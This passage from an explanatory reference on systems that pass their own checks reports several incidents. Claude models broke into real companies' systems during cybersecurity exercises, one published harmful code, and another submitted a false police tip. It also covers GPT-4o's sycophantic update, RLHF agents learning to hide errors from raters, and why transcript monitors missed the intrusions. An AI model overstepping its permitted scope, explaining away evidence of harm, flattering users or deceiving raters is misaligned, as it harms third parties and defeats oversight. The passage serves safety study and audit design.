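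The models had to avoid harming real third parties, but they could not observe whether a target was real. The prompt's statement that everything was simulated served as a proxy for that fact. If the statement were true, no attack could hurt anyone, so every attack counted as harmless under the proxy. When a model attacked an outside system, it caused real harm, but the attack still counted as harmless under the proxy.

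### Four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents in seven runs.

| Model | What happened | How the model described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered the systems of a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and copied and changed user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
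| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code in a public software library, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Entered an outside system near its assigned target | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |

The library removed the code from Mythos 5 in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software.

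In three of the incidents, the model first got stuck on the intended task. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the right target without finding the secret text. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the run, but the command to end it was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

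A working way to end the task might have prevented some of this. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could quit without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within 10 turns only 40% of the time.

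### Seven months without an alarm

No alarm revealed these incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then began reviewing its transcripts, which record its models' reasoning, their actions and the replies they received.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The early Opus 4.6 enters an outside system |
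| April | Earliest of the other three incidents |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its longer analysis |

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had the evidence in its own files, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

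The first scan covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access and included the January incident. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It first selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging but doesn't establish a low miss rate, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four.

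### Evidence that the model explained away

Anthropic's main experiments concern Mythos 5. To test whether evidence that the systems were real was missing or misread, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of actions, described the outputs as simulated in 72%, and did not address whether they were real in 27%.

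Fresh copies might also call many simulated systems real, because designers of these exercises include realistic details. The 79% alone therefore does not show how well the copies' answers distinguish real systems from simulated ones.

The false statement in the prompt gave the model a good reason to start out believing in a simulation. But several independent clues should overcome even a strong initial belief. Suppose the model starts out 99.9% sure that everything is simulated, and then finds ten clues, each three times as probable on the real internet. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1 in 999 to

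$$\frac{3^{10}}{999}\approx 59\text{ to }1,$$

or about 98%.

A model can avoid concluding that its targets are real by assuming that the simulation could produce any clue it sees. When security scanners installed its code, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. The research model tested its connection at length and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. An agent that can't rule out such a replica should take only actions that are safe whether its targets are real or simulated.

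Anthropic also tested whether changing the model's stated belief would change its behaviour. Researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the code, edited the preceding output and let the model continue. With stronger evidence that the system was real, the share of replies in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the rate of actions outside the test environment did not change significantly, staying at about 45%. When the researchers instead added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the code.

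An agent can say that something might be real while giving it a low probability. At one point, when asked for a number, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Anthropic challenged the model in the same way in other cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of those cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

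Even at the lower figure, a 1% chance that the company was real, the agent should not have continued. Continuing would have been justified only if finding the secret text was worth more than a hundredth of the harm from attacking a real company.

### When the target is known to be real

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it described the company's website and users as real but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. The hidden fact that mattered was whether the company had given permission.

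Researchers replayed this run with different clues and measured how often the model acted against the company.

| Added information | Any action against the company | Attempts to change data, get past a login or scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

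Information about permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model had already identified it as real. A designer therefore has to work out which hidden fact the agent's decision depends on before choosing what information to give it.

The model could also work out that it lacked authorisation when asked more specific questions. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When researchers then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, it always said that it had none.

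### Mistaken belief or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as a failure in the test setup. The models had acted on a false belief that Anthropic called arguably reasonable given the prompt. The newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped after recognising a real company, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism.

This account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that reasoning models often hide their true thought processes. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever justified continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

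The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further 10 actions, it would still be going after 100 actions 57% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether those chances are independent.

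Some of the evidence is still consistent with the models mistakenly believing their targets weren't real. An unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan, and none of the models tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic found signs of hidden doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity in 19% of the actions where the model called its environment simulated, but considers this weak evidence. However, a model is reckless if it accepts some chance of harming a stranger and continues for the sake of an exercise, even if it sincerely considers that chance small.

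This kind of behaviour has also occurred without the false statement about internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

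Training may have contributed. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model is usually right when it concludes that it is in one. Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards that conclusion when they are unsure. Anthropic had also prepared tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the model without them more usable. It now calls this a mistake. A version later trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

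Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the exercise, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they wrongly reached that conclusion on the real internet.

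Both accounts come from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from it. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

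### Monitors that inherit the agent's mistake

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that incident. The reasoning in the transcript repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

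Mythos 5 kept calling its targets simulated when they were real. A monitor that accepts this description repeats the agent's error, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

Removing the reasoning can also make monitoring worse. The same monitor would have caught the research model's incident, but only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the actions or results themselves. A designer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any run that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms. A log of network traffic would be a better check on the original fault, because it records connections to outside addresses whatever the agent believes.

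Other monitors had different weaknesses. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents, but they also react to the exercise's instructions, so evaluators can't use them in tests of hacking ability. A classifier that checks each action before a coding agent carries it out would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like an ordinary exercise. A new monitor that blocks escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built it after discovering the incidents, so this result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar failure.

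### A false tip to the police

An agent can cause harm without hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

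The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The tip therefore didn't mislead an investigation, but detectives also had no reason to ask where it came from. According to CBS News, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police then found the tip in the website's records.

Anthropic considers the cases in this report much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and says their real-world impact was minimal. The false tip's minimal impact depended on the website's spam filter. The model could not observe from its task whether anyone would act on what it submitted.

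### Rules that hold in both worlds

Designers can replace a constraint that depends on hidden state with one the agent can check, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's judgement about what is real. In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not a connection exists, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" may be false, and the agent would then have to weigh it against the evidence.

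A correct list of permitted machines is a cautious substitute for knowing which targets are real, though it rules out harmless attacks on simulated machines that nobody listed. The list should identify machines by address, because a name would not have distinguished Opus 4.7's fictional target from the real company.

An instruction can also lose its effect during a long run. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript, near points where the model took harmful actions, and measured how often it stopped.

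| Model turns since the reminder | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The runs behind the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a single instruction at the start would be weak protection. The network itself should block all connections except those to the permitted machines and to the model. Anthropic now asks partners to verify this before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the exercise has a solution. It also asks for a monitor that is given the permitted scope and ends any run that goes beyond it.

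*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. This protects outsiders during testing, but as a result, more of the evidence about a model's behaviour will come from simulations, which the model may recognise.

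## Audit a deployed system for violations its proxy does not show

Simulated tests can miss behaviour that appears only in real use, so someone has to keep checking a system after release. An audit compares a sample of the system's cases with an independent measurement. The next three systems all looked good by their own readings, and their failures took anywhere from days to decades to expose.

### Pulse oximeters

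Doctors need to know whether the oxygen level in a patient's arteries is dangerously low. A pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a finger, estimates this level from how the blood absorbs red and infrared light. The reading is a quick, painless proxy that is close enough for most patients. A laboratory test of arterial blood is more reliable, but it requires drawing blood.

Skin pigment can affect an oximeter's light reading. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared oximeter readings with arterial samples. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. Doctors call this *occult hypoxemia*. The oximeter does not detect the violation, so a hospital may send the patient home.

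An overall error rate can hide the difference between groups. In a hospital where one such reading in ten came from a Black patient, the combined rate would be 4.4%, not far above the rate for White patients. An average error can also hide it. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 151,070 patients in which the average error was +0.6 percentage points for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients. But the standard deviations were 9.1 and 6.3 points, respectively, so large overestimates were probably more common among Black patients.

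Later studies found the same pattern in other groups. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of readings and found occult hypoxemia in 9.6% of pairs from Black children and 5.8% of pairs from White children. Much of the research covers very ill patients, but *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a similar difference on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. There, after an oximeter reading closely matched a blood sample, later readings were less reliable for Black patients than for White patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence of clinical harm suggestive but insufficient for firm conclusions.

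Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013, the US regulator, the FDA, recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's stricter draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA still listed it as a draft in June 2026, and even the final version would not be binding.

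### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that predicted each patient's medical costs rather than their health needs. Cost is a plausible proxy for need because sicker people usually receive more care, and insurers already record costs.

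The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues also had health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

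Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a gap that Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the qualifying score with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

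An outside evaluation by the Society of Actuaries compared the 10 most widely used algorithms, including this one, but it also measured their accuracy by cost and did not reveal the bias. Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

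The study, published in October 2019, used patient data from 2013 to 2015. The evidence was in the hospital's own records, but someone had to compare those records with the scores to find it.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged such *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval.

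The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The trial before launch measured similar ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant, but may not learn for weeks whether its advice was good.

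### Raters who see only part of what happened

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to behave in ways that people prefer when they compare examples. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what the model learns when those people see only part of what it did.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$. The rater sees only the observations $O(s)$ and forms a belief $B$ about which run produced them. The rater then scores the run by its expected value under that belief:

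$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it trains the model to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. If harm counts as negative value, the difference $G_{\text{obs}}-G$ is the proxy gap.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, and scores the run −3, the average of the two.

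| Behaviour | True average value | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | −3 |

Training on these scores teaches the agent to hide errors. With these invented values, hiding errors scores higher unless the rater thinks more than 83% of empty logs come from hidden failures.

More suspicious raters can cause a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, a suspicious rater may assume the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print long logs as proof of its work, even though the rater would rather not read them.

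Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways in which training on approval can go wrong in their model. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's runs, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. A policy's average score is then its true value plus $E^+$ minus $E^-$. A policy that scores higher than the best policy but has a lower true value must therefore have a larger $E^+$ than the best policy, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or a smaller $E^-$, which it calls *overjustification*. Neither requires the model to intend to deceive. The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and that the same run always produces the same observations.

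Training can sometimes correct for the raters' limited view if the designer knows what they see and believe. In four small tests with a simulated rater, this correction produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck. The correction cannot recover preferences that the ratings do not reveal. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent tried to suppress errors, the ratings do not show whether people object to the attempt. Designers can also let some raters inspect complete runs at a higher cost, which amounts to auditing during training.

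Experiments have found related behaviour in language models. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that models can learn to deceive raters who have a partial view or too little time. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, later studied how a model's priorities change during training. According to Apollo's summary in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, so the experiment does not show how often released models behave this way.

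### How many cases to check

Suppose a share $p$ of a system's cases are breaches and an auditor checks $n$ cases at random. The probability of finding no breach is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. To show that fewer than one case in 10,000 is a breach, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks with no breaches. If the audit finds one breach, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the auditor needs about 47,000 checks to support the same claim.

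The bound applies only to the cases the auditor sampled from. An audit completed in August 2025 would not have covered the software release that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses the next month.

*Stratified sampling* divides the cases into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose breaches happen only in a risky group that makes up 2% of cases, and 0.5% of that group are breaches, so the overall rate is one in 10,000. A random sample of 600 cases would include about 12 from the risky group and have only a 6% chance of including a breach. If all 600 cases came from the risky group, the chance would be 95%.

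If those 600 checks found nothing, the breach rate in the risky group would be below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Those breaches would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. The auditor still needs evidence about the other 98% of cases. Sometimes the definition of the breach rules them out, since a car cannot illegally pass a school bus when none is there. Otherwise, the auditor must also check tens of thousands of ordinary cases.

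Stratification also shows whether a test includes enough people from each group. The FDA's 2013 recommendation allowed a test to include only two people with dark skin. If each person counts as one check and neither has a dangerous error, the rate of dangerous errors among people with dark skin could still be as high as 78%. With 38 people, about a quarter of the 150 in the new draft, that upper limit falls to 7.6%. Real oximeter tests take several readings per person and measure the size of the errors, but more readings from the same two people cannot show how much the error varies between people.

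These calculations assume that the check detects every breach. If it detects only a share $q$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(qn)$. With $q=0.8$, the claim of one in 10,000 requires 37,500 clean checks. If the check cannot detect breaches, $q$ is zero and there is no bound, however many cases the auditor examines. The actuaries could have checked a million patients' costs without finding that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

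An auditor can estimate $q$ by mixing known breaches into the sample. If the auditor adds 60 and the check catches them all, $q$ is at least 95% with 95% confidence. But the estimate holds only for breaches like the ones the auditor thought to include.

### Who can supply an independent measurement

Another sensor can supply the missing measurement if it fails for different reasons than the first. Arterial blood tests did this for pulse oximeters, and cameras on the buses did it for Waymo. When the measurement is costly or invasive, as drawing blood is, auditors can use it on a sample of cases. They should choose the sample themselves, because doctors mostly order arterial tests for patients they are already worried about.

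People affected by a system may notice harm that no sensor records, but they can also miss it. A patient whom the cost algorithm passed over might never have learned that the programme existed. Many ChatGPT users liked the replies that flattered them. The organisations that Anthropic contacted after Claude broke into their systems had not noticed the intrusions.

Incident reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. They rarely show how common it is, because they leave out unreported failures and the cases in which nothing went wrong. Someone also has to follow up on the reports. For pulse oximeters, decades passed between the first reports and the stricter draft guidance.

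Outside evaluators can look for failures a company has missed, but until recently they often tested only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because that behaviour arose earlier in development. Some evaluators now work inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

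On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

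The team's first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

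OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's assignment is close to an audit for undetected violations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even a thorough search would bound the breach rate only for the run it covered.

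Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm information from staff that Apollo cannot establish independently |
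| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a few models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the evaluators have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. These limits matter because employees can point evaluators to problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the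 evaluators.

Payment can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see the evidence that the public cannot.

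### The incidents compared

The table covers the main incidents in this reference, along with one privacy failure from a test.

| Incident | True requirement | Why it looked acceptable | What revealed the breach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeters | Detect low blood oxygen in every patient | Readings were close enough for most patients | Paired arterial samples | Decades from first reports to stricter draft guidance |
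| Health-cost algorithm | Give extra help to the sickest patients | It predicted costs accurately for both groups | Health records compared with risk scores | About 4 to 6 years from the data to publication |
| GPT-4o update | Do not flatter users or encourage harmful impulses | Standard tests and user ratings were good | Wider use and feedback | 3 days from the start of release |
| Heart drugs in the CAST trial | Prevent deaths | The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats | Deaths compared with a placebo group | 10 months of follow-up on average |
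| Cruise collision | Do not move while a person is under the car | The software detected a side collision | People watching the car's video | Less than a day |
| Waymo and school buses | Remain stopped while a bus shows its stop signals | The software wrongly judged that it should move | Waymo's monitoring and cameras on buses | Less than a month from the faulty release to the first known violation |
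| Claude's message to Nora, in a test | Share only the appropriate items | The agent completed the task | A separate list of items to leave out | Found when the run was graded |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Do not help attackers | Each task looked like legitimate security work | Sustained activity across many requests | Not public |
| Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity exercises | Do not harm real third parties | The prompts described everything as simulated | A review of old transcripts | Up to 7 months |
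| Claude's false police tip | Do not submit false information to real services | The task was to invent and perform examples | Anthropic's investigation | 81 days until Anthropic told the police |
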